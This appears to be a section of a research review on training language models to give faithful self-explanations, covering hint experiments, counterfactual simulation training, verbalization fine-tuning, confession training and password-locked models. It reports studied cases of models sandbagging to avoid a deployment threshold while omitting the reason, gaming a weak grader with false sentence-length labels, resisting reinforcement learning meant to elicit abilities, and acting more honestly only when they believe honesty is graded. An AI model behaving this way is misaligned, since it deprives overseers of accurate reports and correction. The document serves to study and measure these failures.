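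Training may also change only the copy's willingness to give a certain answer. When Karvonen and colleagues asked untrained models whether removing a hint would change their answer, Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost never did. Either model could have become more accurate just by being less one-sided. The researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the hint mattered gets a higher "yes" score than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Raising the "yes" score equally in every case leaves the ranking of the cases, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Training raised the AUROC of both models, so it did more than correct their bias towards one answer.

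### Training a model to describe its own internals

Li and colleagues trained models to answer three types of question about a fixed target model.

**What does this feature represent?** A language model turns text into vectors, long lists of numbers that change from layer to layer. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on these vectors, breaks them down into a large number of directions called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. If a feature becomes active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". To label features automatically, researchers have a simulator predict from each candidate description where in a text the feature would be active. They keep the description whose predictions correlate best with the measured activity:

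$$E^* = \arg\max_{E}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{corr}_t\big(a(x,t),\, \hat a(x,t,E)\big)\right].$$

Here $a(x,t)$ is the feature's measured activity at position $t$ of text $x$, and $\hat a$ is the simulator's prediction. For their main experiment, Li and colleagues took descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public collection. They gave the explainer each feature's vector in place of a word and trained it to write the matching description.

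**What happens if part of the internal activity changes?** Given "Paris is the capital of", the target model continues with "France". The researchers ran it again with activation patching, replacing its internal activity at one word, over a block of layers, with the activity from "Rome is the capital of". If the model then said "Italy", the correct explanation was that the output changes to Italy. They balanced the set so that the output changed in half the cases.

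In the hint experiment, the explainer predicts whether removing a hint from the input would change the answer, and if so, to what.

For features, the researchers compared the trained model with two alternatives. SelfIE, an existing method, puts the feature's vector into a prompt that asks the untrained model for a definition. The result depends on the vector's scale, so they tried five scales and kept the best description, which makes 40.1 a generous score for an untrained model. The nearest-neighbour method copies the description of the training feature most similar to the new one, without using a language model.

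| Method | Judge's score, held-out features | Simulator score, held-out features | Simulator score, whole activity vectors | Simulator score, differences between vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The held-out set had 1,550 features, 50 from each of 31 layers. The last two columns show results for kinds of vectors that the training set did not include.

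On the judge's score, copying the nearest training description recovers 18 of the 36 points that separate the untrained model from the trained one. About half of the gap could therefore come from reusing the training descriptions, with no further ability to read the model's internal activity. On whole activity vectors, however, copying does worse than the untrained model and the trained model does better than both, so copying can't explain the trained model's improvement there.

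Activation patching produced a similar contrast between trained and untrained models. Qwen3-8B predicted the result of patching exactly in 5.0% of cases before training and 64.0% after. These scores are compatible with Li and colleagues' view that models often have to acquire the ability through fine-tuning, but an untrained model may fail because it has never seen a vector in place of a word.

With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the full training set, Llama reached 71% of the judge's score it reached with the full set. That is about 54 points, not far below the 58.5 that the nearest-neighbour method reached with all the data. On the three simulator measures, Llama reached 80% to 89% of its final scores, which already put it ahead of the nearest-neighbour method. The claim that self-explanation needs roughly a hundred times less data is based on these results. They suggest that the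 model already had much of what the task requires. But if training covered the same 31 layers as the test, 0.8% is still about 32,000 features, which is enough to teach a good deal more than a format.

### One-word explanations

Measuring internal activity requires access to a model's internals and, for features, a trained autoencoder. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) used a simpler measurement, the effect of hiding a single word. The study used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, an instruction-following model based on Llama 2. The models classified tweets as positive or negative (Sentiment140), decided whether one sentence followed from another (SNLI), and sorted news items by topic (AGNews).

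For each word $w$ in an input $x$, the researchers replaced the word with "[REDACTED]" and measured how far the probability of the model's own prediction $\hat y$ fell:

$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{-w}).$$

Suppose a model gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.95 for "I hate waking up early". If removing "hate" lowers this to 0.40 and removing "early" lowers it to 0.93, the influence of "hate" is 0.55 and that of "early" is 0.02. The word with the greatest influence becomes the explanation.

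The researchers then write this explanation in three styles. In attribution, the model names the word. In redaction, it rewrites the sentence with the word blanked out. In the counterfactual style, it swaps the word for one that should reverse the prediction, as in "I love waking up early". An explanation counts as faithful if removing the named word, or feeding the edited sentence back in, changes the model's prediction.

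Doi and colleagues call these explanations pseudo-faithful, which fits their low scores. On tweets, removing the one word the 7B model itself named changed the prediction 12.4% of the time, while removing the word in the constructed explanation changed it 34.2% of the time. So in most cases, removing even the most influential word didn't change the prediction. Many predictions depend on several words, so a one-word answer can't explain them.

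They trained each model on 50,000 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples from its original training to preserve its other skills. The table shows the 13B model's faithfulness before and after training.

| Style | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| Redaction | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
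| Counterfactual | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Scores rose in 15 of 18 comparisons across both model sizes. Training on correct classifications instead of explanations usually did little or made faithfulness worse, so the improvement didn't come from better classification. It also didn't come simply from following instructions more often, because the researchers excluded explanations that broke the format rules. Because of this exclusion, the scores before and after training cover somewhat different sets of cases.

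How well the training carried over to new settings depended on the style of explanation. After attribution training on tweets, the 13B model's attributions became more faithful on the other two tasks, by 0.072 for sentence pairs and 0.044 for news. Models trained on redaction or counterfactuals did poorly on new tasks. Attribution also transferred best when the models could name as many words as they liked. In that setting, the 13B model's score on tweets rose from 0.234 to 0.435 after training, although it had trained only on single words. A model trained to name important words also got better at redacting them and at writing counterfactuals, although it had practised neither.

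Doi and colleagues considered whether the model had merely learned a shortcut. They found that a model trained on tweets named words like "hate" and "can't" for tweets, but "Iraq" and "Google" for news, so it wasn't reusing one fixed vocabulary. But any reader could guess that "hate" makes a tweet negative. The model may have learned which words usually affect a classifier's output, or which words affect its own, and the results fit both explanations equally well. Telling them apart would require training a different model on the same explanations, which this experiment didn't include.

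The cross-style result is encouraging for a reference, because an evaluator can't train on every form an explanation might take. The absolute scores are less encouraging, because if the reference is faithful only 26% of the time, the original model could easily have a better explanation that neither version gives.

### Finding causes that nobody planted

Researchers who use hints or one-word explanations decide in advance what can count as a cause. Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find causes in ordinary conversations, where the possible causes aren't known beforehand.

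It starts by giving the target model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and sampling several responses to each. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each behaviour, it writes a yes-or-no question that another model can answer by reading a single response, such as whether the response gets the range of a function wrong. The question stays fixed so the rates from different experiments are comparable. Next, the investigator edits the prompt, samples new responses, and measures how the rate changes. It runs about 5 to 8 experiments for each item of training data and 10 to 15 for each item of test data. Finally, a judging model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the researchers discard the weaker investigations.

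The investigation of Gemma's mistake about randomNum shows how this narrows down a cause. Gemma got the range wrong 93% of the time even when the investigator showed it the function without the rest of the rain animation script, so the mistake didn't depend on the surrounding code. The error rate was 57% with the parameters named "upper" and "lower", and 20% with "range" and "offset". Gemma made the mistake more often when the names suggested limits more strongly. A code comment explaining what the parameters did reduced the rate only from 87% to 73%.

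Other causes are harder to guess. One model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user's prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" in its place, the story remained a comedy.

Each investigation for the training set cost about $0.90 in investigator fees, and all 28,330 cost about $26,000. A cheaper investigator can do the work for less than a tenth of that. It may find less interesting behaviours, but the labels are still valid because they come from the reruns, not from the investigator's opinion. The labels do contain some noise, because the training runs used only ten responses per prompt. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it, two sets of ten responses will still differ by 50 percentage points or more about 4% of the time, and the edit will wrongly count as a cause.

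### Yes-or-no predictions and free explanations

Each investigation provides two kinds of training data. One is a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour, with the measured answers. The other is the investigator's written report, which lists the causes and the experiments that support them. Karvonen and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on each kind. Opus investigated Qwen3-8B, so any improvement in Qwen3-8B might come partly from the stronger model's skill. To rule this out, they had Qwen3.5-397B investigate itself.

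They then tested the copies on hints, which the training had not targeted. In one test, a user gave an opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. In the other, an exam question came with a cue such as a professor's view. The opinion or cue had changed the model's answer in half of the cases, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows accuracies calculated from the published rates. The last column is for Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without any special training.

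| Task and model | Test | Untrained | Trained | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Yes or no, Qwen3-8B | Exam cues | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Yes or no, Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Yes or no, Qwen3.5-397B | Exam cues | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |
| Free explanation, Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| Free explanation, Qwen3-8B | Exam cues | 54% | 50.5% | 73.5% |
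| Free explanation, Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Free explanation, Qwen3.5-397B | Exam cues | 67.5% | 70.5% | 77.5% |

Training on yes-or-no questions helped in every test. It also helped on new investigations, including some that started from an automated safety-testing tool instead of user conversations. There the trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus. When the researchers put back the cases they had filtered out, many of which had vague causes, the trained models scored slightly higher than Opus.

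Training on free explanations gave a clear improvement only for the 397B model. Averaged over the two tests, its accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68, compared with 0.64 for Opus. Nearly all of the rise came from the test with users' opinions. On exam cues, the gain was 3 points on 300 cases, which could be due to chance.

The trained models' free explanations also helped weak simulators and misled strong ones. Karvonen and colleagues used five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, and found that explanations from the untrained models helped none of them. Mayne and colleagues got better results without training, but their models were explaining classifications of tidy tabular data, which have few possible causes that the model can easily name.

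Yes-or-no training may work better partly because the whole loss falls on the one word that matters. In a long report, most of the loss comes from words that any fluent writer could predict. But length can't be the whole reason, because Karvonen and colleagues also trained on a short paragraph and got results much like those from the full report. Another reason may be that the reports are less accurate than the yes-or-no labels. The researchers expect many reports to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, whereas each label records a measured result.

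The training that works best produces a model that can judge a suggested cause but doesn't suggest any, and the training that produces explanations isn't reliable. An evaluator could compromise by having another model propose causes and asking the trained copy to say yes or no to each. Proposing causes may be fairly easy. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an interpretability tool had uncovered the cause of a strange behaviour, and asked older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. But false alarms add up over a long list of suggestions. The trained Qwen3-8B wrongly said yes in 9% of cases with users' opinions and 53% with exam cues. Even at the lower rate, 50 wrong suggestions would leave four or five false causes in the explanation.

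### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) applied the cross-model control, in which a different model trains on the same records, to simple predictions. They define introspection as acquiring knowledge that comes from a model's internal states and not from its training data. They asked models to predict a property of their own response to a hypothetical prompt, such as whether a number they produced would be even or odd. Training on about 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. Models trained to predict themselves predicted their own behaviour about 17 percentage points more accurately than other models trained on that behaviour did, but the approach failed on more complex tasks. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Binder and colleagues also found no advantage in predicting the effect of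 a hint.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that models had an advantage in explaining themselves on all three question types. For descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's features, Llama scored 76.2 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. For the effects of activation patching on Qwen, Qwen scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%. On the third type, which used hints, Qwen led Llama by 25 points.

These three results have different implications. With features, the explainer receives a vector from inside the target model. A model that represents text differently has to learn to translate that vector, which may account for most of its disadvantage. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features as well as it did itself, with judge's scores of 77.0 and 77.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 when it had to learn the translation from scratch, but 74.1 when the researchers trained it beforehand. Similar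 internals seem to matter here, rather than being the same model. An evaluator who wanted such descriptions could train a sibling model with little loss in quality.

The hint experiment avoids this problem because the explainer sees only text. But Qwen has another advantage over Llama there, because it can find out what it would have answered without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question again. If Llama does the same, it gets its own answer, which may differ from Qwen's. Qwen could therefore predict its own behaviour better than Llama could, even without access to what swayed it the first time.

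Others have made a similar objection to self-prediction in general. According to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), a model may predict its own outputs better than another model's simply because the two models differ in their training data or built-in tendencies. A reader of the online post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* offered the analogy of splitting a dataset at random into two halves and fitting a linear and a logistic regression to each. If the two linear models agree with each other more than with the logistic ones, that doesn't make linear regression introspective.

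This kind of advantage is still useful for building a reference. It lets the copy give better explanations than an outsider could produce from the same data, so an evaluator who relied on an outsider would set the standard too low. But it is weak evidence that the original was holding anything back, because a model that can work out its unhinted answer by trying the question again may not have had an explanation ready when first asked for one.

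Karvonen and colleagues found the tie with the same pair of models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B (the instruction-tuned version), and it held in both directions. All four trained models came close to Opus 4.8 or matched it, which suggests that they were learning what a capable reader could infer from the transcript. If so, a reference trained this way shows how well anyone could explain the model's behaviour. Because of this result, an evaluator who suspects a model of deliberately underperforming could build the reference from a different model that has no part in the deception.

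**Why the results conflict.** The choice of models can't explain the difference between the results of Li and colleagues and those of Karvonen and colleagues, who used nearly the same pair. The tasks may explain it. In the hint experiment by Li and colleagues, the target's answer is a single letter, which a model can work out again in one step. With CHIVE, the model has to predict how often some feature would appear in long responses to an edited prompt, and answer yes or no immediately. It can't try the question again because it has no room to write out those responses first. This explanation also fits the failure of Binder and colleagues on complex tasks, but not their failure to find an advantage with hints, which ought to be an easy case. Karvonen and colleagues mention that the effect may simply be fragile, and note that the earlier experiment used a different pair of models, GPT-4o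 and Llama-3-70B.

They also suggest that their models may have needed more data. On a broad task, a model has to learn what the target generally does before any private information can improve its predictions. With hints there is less to learn, so the advantage would appear sooner. On the feature descriptions, however, more data narrowed Llama's lead over Qwen. Llama scored about 54 points to Qwen's 25 with 0.8% of the data, and 76 to 70 with all of it. This may only be because Qwen needed the extra examples to learn the translation. Repeating the CHIVE comparison with training sets of several sizes would test the suggestion directly.

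The most recent result suggests that a model has a large advantage over other models in explaining its own conduct. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate role called the observer. The supervised training mixed the planted traits with questions about what the model would do next. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote these questions after reading five sampled responses. The tests covered different matters, such as whether the model had changed a moral judgement to please the user or falsely claimed to have run code. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.684 for Inkling-Small and 0.647 for Nemotron 3 Super, two larger models trained on the same data.

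That comparison isn't decisive, because an outside model that only read the transcripts, with none of this training, scored 0.828 on the same tests. The two cross-trained models must therefore have fallen short for some reason other than a lack of access to Qwen's internals. They may have been poor at the task to begin with, or the training may have suited them badly. It is probably fairer to compare the observer's 0.907 with the outside model's 0.828, which still favours the observer but doesn't hold the training data constant. The researchers say they can't tell whether the observer reports on internal states or has just learned to model the assistant's behaviour. They tested only its yes-or-no judgements, not its free explanations.

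A cross-model control therefore needs its own check. Before treating the other model's low score as evidence that the copy has special access, the evaluator should measure how well the other model did before training and whether it can learn to explain itself from the same kind of data. If it can't, its failure to explain the suspect model is not evidence of that access.

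## Reinforcement learning that rewards informative explanations

Supervised fine-tuning needs example explanations for the model to copy, but often nobody can write the ideal one. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it only requires a way to check the explanations the model writes, such as removing a hint from the prompt to see whether the answer changes.

### The training loop

Suppose a hint changes a model's answer from B to A. The evaluator samples eight explanations of the answer. Six discuss only the subject of the question, and two name the hint. A scoring rule gives those two a reward of 1 and the others 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, then compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

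$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

The mean reward $\bar r$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation $\sigma_r$ is 0.43, so the advantage $A_i$ is about 1.73 for the two explanations that name the hint and −0.58 for the other six. Training makes explanations that name the hint more probable and the others less so. The updated model then writes eight new explanations, more of which should name the hint, and the process repeats.

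What the model learns depends on the scoring rule. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* rewards an explanation for mentioning factors that influenced the decision and for leaving out factors that didn't. The researchers recompute each factor's influence at every training step, so the reward reflects the model's current behaviour.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes a broader rule that uses simulatability as the reward. This rewards a model for describing its policy accurately, whether or not the policy is good. For example, a model might explain that it refuses any prompt containing the word "bomb" and no others. That policy would be foolish, but the explanation would earn a high score if it were accurate.

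### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts call their method Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST). They applied it mainly to two large open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, using 1,000 training questions from most datasets and 640 from a smaller set of legal questions.

Each training case is a pair of inputs. One physics question asks whether the Sun's pull on Mars would be four times or twice as strong if the Sun were twice as massive. In one version, a comment beside "four times" marks it as the correct answer and adds that the language model shouldn't see the note. The other version has no comment. The model reasons before answering each version. With the comment, gpt-oss-120b said "four times", and its reasoning merely asserted that this was correct. Without the comment, it said "twice".

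A simulator then reads the first question, the model's reasoning and its answer, and predicts the answer to the second question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. The simulator also predicts without the reasoning, as a baseline.

If the reasoning fails this test, an untrained copy of the same model rewrites it. The copy sees both questions, both answers, both pieces of reasoning and a description of the cue. It is told to argue for the answer the model gave without the cue, then state that the cue is making it change its answer. If the cue had no effect, the copy has to say that instead. It gets up to ten attempts to write reasoning that lets the simulator predict correctly. For cues, it succeeds nearly every time. It needs no insight into itself to do this, because it has already seen how the cue affected the answer.

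The training loss uses both the good reasoning and the bad. For a question $x$, let $(r^+, y^+)$ be faithful reasoning with its answer and $(r^-, y^-)$ the unfaithful kind. Then

$$L = -R\log p(r^+,y^+\mid x) - \lambda R\log\big(1-p(r^-,y^-\mid x)+\epsilon\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary supervised loss. The second term makes the unfaithful reasoning less probable and has a smaller weight, $\lambda = 0.4$. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents taking the logarithm of zero. Hase and Potts set the reward weight $R$ to 5 where the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction, for better or worse.

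Rewriting gives nearly every question a good example. If 80% of the model's first attempts are faithful and the copy repairs 90% of the rest, 98% of the questions have one. The trained model then answers the questions again, and the process repeats for up to six rounds. For questions with cues, Hase and Potts sample only one response each, which makes CST closer to repeated supervised fine-tuning than to ordinary reinforcement learning. For general questions, where rewriting is harder, they sample 16.

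### Large gains on cues, small gains elsewhere

CST raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets and by 35 points on a fifth, MMLU. (Hase and Potts call these accuracy points in their abstract, but they are G-mean points.) G-mean measures how well the model both admits real influence and avoids claiming false influence. On one dataset of logical inferences, the simulator detected 12% of swayed answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers improved little, so the gains came from information in the reasoning.

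The table gives G-means from several of their experiments, all with training on MMLU.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Unseen cues, MMLU | 35% | 61% |
| Qwen3-235B | Unseen cues, MMLU | 35% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Science questions (ARC) | 55% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 25% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | Cues for an answer | 34% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | Cues against an answer | 53% | 57% |

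The first two rows suggest that the explanation gap can grow with model size. By default, the larger Qwen's explanations were no more informative than the smaller one's, but they improved more with training.

On general questions, which change the original question in less predictable ways, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On MMLU it didn't rise at all. Another experiment may explain why. The researchers moved the cue to the second question, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. The trained model picked a cue to discuss, and when it picked the wrong one, its explanation didn't help the simulator. On general questions, the model also isn't told which detail will change, so it may be able to explain its own behaviour well enough but still pick the wrong part to explain.

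The last row of the table is harder to explain. These cues count against an answer, for example through a comment marking it as incorrect. Since every question had two options, a cue against one favours the other. Qwen3-235B trained on these very cues and learned the training examples perfectly, yet its score on new questions hardly moved. Hase and Potts suspect that the problem is negation, which language models have handled badly before. An evaluator who found a gap of 4 points here couldn't conclude that the default explanations were close to the model's best, because the training had failed to generalise.

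On Qwen3-235B, CST raised the G-mean by 35.9 points. The best of the four prompts, which described the simulation test, raised it by 11.1 points, or 31% as much. That prompt didn't tell the model what the cue had done, so it is a reasonable prompt in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense, and the model already had at least that much of the ability.

The comparison is less informative for gpt-oss-120b. Instructions hardly change its style of reasoning, so the researchers could only vary its "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much it thinks before answering. Raising the effort made little difference, and CST beat the best setting by 35 points. The researchers didn't test a prompt asking the model to be more open about its reasons, so the 35 points can't be attributed to training alone.

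Hase and Potts also trained gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning alone, using eight samples per question and no rewriting. The model took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean of 78%, compared with two hours when rewriting was used. On unseen cues, it reached 81% with rewriting but levelled off around 67% without it. They had chosen the simulator that suited reinforcement learning best, and reinforcement learning did much worse with most others. An evaluator who can measure a cue's effect is therefore better off writing the result into an example than waiting for the model to produce it.

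### Reasoning before the answer is not an account given afterwards

After CST, gpt-oss-120b works through the Mars question and finds that doubling the Sun's mass doubles its pull. It notes that the comment's answer "seems wrong physically", then gives that answer anyway because it is in the comment. A reader can now predict how the model would answer without the comment.

But the model wrote this reasoning before its answer, and the reasoning may have helped produce the answer. A model that writes "I would say twice, but I'll follow the note" and then follows the note has made its explanation true, without having to work out what caused an earlier decision. A high score after CST therefore shows that the copy can reason openly, but it is weaker evidence that the original could have explained its answer of "four times" after giving it. An evaluator interested in explanations given after the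 answer needs to train the copy on that kind of explanation.

### Verbalization fine-tuning

Turpin and colleagues also trained the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, using a method they call verbalization fine-tuning (VFT). Claude 4 Sonnet minimally edited reasoning that Llama had written without a cue, so that the reasoning acknowledged the cue and ended on the cued answer. They trained Llama on two kinds of cue and tested it on five others. As in CST, the edits start from the model's own reasoning. But VFT uses a judge to decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue's influence, while CST tests whether a simulator can predict the other answer.

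Hase and Potts compared the two methods on gpt-oss-120b. CST raised the G-mean by 27 points, and VFT raised it by 5. They ran both methods themselves, and CST has the advantage of repeated rounds and of bad examples to move away from.

Turpin and colleagues instead tested whether a model that learns to exploit a faulty reward will say that it is doing so. After VFT, they trained Llama with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for choosing the wrong answer a cue pointed to, regardless of its reasoning. Llama soon followed the cues more than 99% of the time, with or without VFT. The VFT model's rate of acknowledging the cues rose from 43% to 94%, while the ordinary model's rose from 8% to 11%. A third version, which had first learned to ignore cues, ended up acknowledging them 1% of the time.

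The 94% is hard to interpret because the cue decided every answer by the end of training, so a model that always claimed influence would always be right. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on swayed answers and on unswayed answers, is 50% for a model that claims influence at random. The trained model's balanced accuracy started at 68%, peaked at 77% during training, and fell to 57% as the model began to claim influence almost every time. Its acknowledgements also became less informative. In most of those from before reinforcement learning, the model gave both the cued answer and the one it would otherwise have chosen. Later, it tended to say only that there was a hint pointing to C, so a reader couldn't learn what it would have said without the hint.

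### Confessions after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report on its answer after giving it. A system message asks for this report, called a confession, in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A separate reward model grades the confession for honesty and completeness. This grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it.

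OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of its misbehaviour that it hid depends on how often it misbehaved, and would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of all cases or 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. Confessions also worked when the model answered without writing any reasoning, so it wasn't just summarising reasoning it had written.

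A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compares confessions before and after a newer version of the training. This comparison comes closer to measuring an explanation gap. A judge sorted the confessions by what they said about a particular kind of bad behaviour. When the behaviour had occurred, training made the model much more likely to say that it had failed an objective because of it, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. When the behaviour hadn't occurred, training changed little, because even before it, the model rarely confessed falsely.

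The trained model seemed to do worse on one test, the test for sandbagging. The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues regard these as borderline cases. But someone who wants to know why the model did badly would need the reason it left out.

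Neither post directly addresses whether the training gives the model new knowledge or makes it more willing to share what it knows, but most of their reasoning is about willingness. OpenAI observes that models confess to things they hide in their main answers, and attributes this to the separate reward. It attributes most of the remaining failures to real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. On this view, training makes the model willing to report what it knows but can't help with what it doesn't know.

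The comparison before and after training is consistent with this view but doesn't prove it. A model that moves from "I'm not sure whether I broke the rule" to "I broke the rule" may have become more candid, or it may have learned from the grader what counts as breaking a rule. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model can draw on the internal activity that produced its answer. They haven't yet tested whether it reports more accurately on its own transcripts than on another model's, which would help show whether it uses that activity.

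In tests, a monitor reading confessions was also often worse than one reading the model's reasoning at detecting whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In a confession, the model reports whether it broke any instructions, and following a hint may not break any.

Confession training alters the same weights that produce the ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an alternative that puts honest reporting in a LoRA adapter that stays off while the main model answers.

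### Explanations that please the scorer

Any scoring rule can reward the wrong thing. Barak and colleagues accept that a model could fool the grader of its confessions, but argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. For example, on a hard programming task, an honest solution might have a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, the model can point to the trick in its own code, which is easy to verify. If the grader accepts a false denial half of the time and an honest admission more often, an honest confession earns more reward on average.

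They tested this with a weak grader. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the grader caught fewer bad letters. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

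The argument works well for word counts, which are easy to check once someone has pointed out the problem. It works least well for deliberately weak work on an open-ended task, where the evaluator most needs the model to confess. Suppose the grader would notice the deception only 2% of the time, but would misunderstand or disbelieve an honest admission 10% of the time. Staying silent would then earn the reward in 98% of cases and confessing in 90%, so training would favour silence.

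A reward for admitting faults can also produce false admissions. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), researchers rewarded models for honest verdicts on whether programs were correct or buggy. For code, they found almost no reward settings that raised honesty from the start without also leading the model to start calling correct programs buggy. The harm can be temporary, as in one run where a coding model's rate of recognising correct programs fell from 74% to 65% and then rose to 78%.

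The model can raise its reward by changing its behaviour as well as its explanations. In CST, the examples with the greatest weight are mostly those in which a cue changed the model's answer and the model said so in its reasoning. Training on them encourages the model to follow cues as well as to admit following them. Hase and Potts found that a weight above 5 could make their models follow cues more often. They chose 5 partly because it kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in the larger models.

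Honesty may also depend on what the model thinks is being rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares early and late training checkpoints from the line of models that includes OpenAI's o3. Researchers gave the checkpoints different beliefs about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early checkpoint behaved much the same either way. The late one broke its promises far less often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, doing so in 9% of cases. A reference model trained with an honesty reward could likewise be frank because it believes honesty is rewarded. Its explanations would still show what the model can explain when frankness is rewarded, but they would be a poor guide to what it says when it believes nobody is grading its honesty.

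An evaluator can guard against some of this by scoring the finished reference with a simulator or judge that was not used in training. If the gain disappears under the new scorer, the copy has probably learned to produce whatever the training scorer rated highly.

### Explanations the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can strengthen an explanation only after the model has written it. If a model names the real cause with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one such explanation among $k$ independent samples is

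$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each sample names the cause with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of eight samples names it is 64% when $p$ is 12%, but only 8% when $p$ is 1%. If none of the samples names the cause, they all get the same low reward, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question, however often the evaluator repeats it.

In Turpin and colleagues' work, acknowledgements became common only in the model that had already learned to make them, which illustrates how much the starting point matters. However, their training didn't reward acknowledgements. Reinforcement learning that does can make progress even from a low starting rate, as Hase and Potts found with pure reinforcement learning, although their progress was slow.

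*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks changed mainly the first two tokens of a response. When researchers started the response of a model without this training with the favoured opening, its accuracy matched what about 100 steps of training achieved for Olmo-3-7B, and 50 for Qwen3-14B. Those tasks had checkable answers, and explanations may not work the same way, but an evaluator could easily test this. Before crediting training with a better explanation, they could start the original model's reply with "What pushed me towards this answer was" and measure how much of the gap between the two models' explanations closes.

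Demonstrations can supply explanations that the model would never sample. The rewriting in CST does this, and so does VFT before reinforcement learning. Neither helps when nobody has identified the cause, because then nobody knows what explanation to write.

A model might also deliberately avoid the revealing explanation. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) showed that models can be made to resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities. So if the reward stays flat throughout training, the evaluator can't tell from the scores alone whether the model has no better explanation or is withholding one.

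## Tests on models known to hide an ability

Researchers can test how well fine-tuning brings out an ability by first hiding that ability in a model. They know the ability exists and roughly how well the model performs with it, so they can measure how much of that performance the training recovers. This check doesn't work on ordinary models, because nobody knows in advance how well they can perform. Greenblatt and colleagues add that researchers know of only a few natural cases in which a model has an ability but fails to show it.

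### How researchers lock an ability

A password-locked model performs well only when the prompt contains a password. To build one, researchers collect answers to the same problems from a strong model and a much weaker one. They then take the base model that the strong model came from and train it on both sets of answers:

$$D = \{(x,\ y_{\text{weak}})\}\ \cup\ \{(\text{password} + x + \text{password},\ y_{\text{strong}})\}.$$

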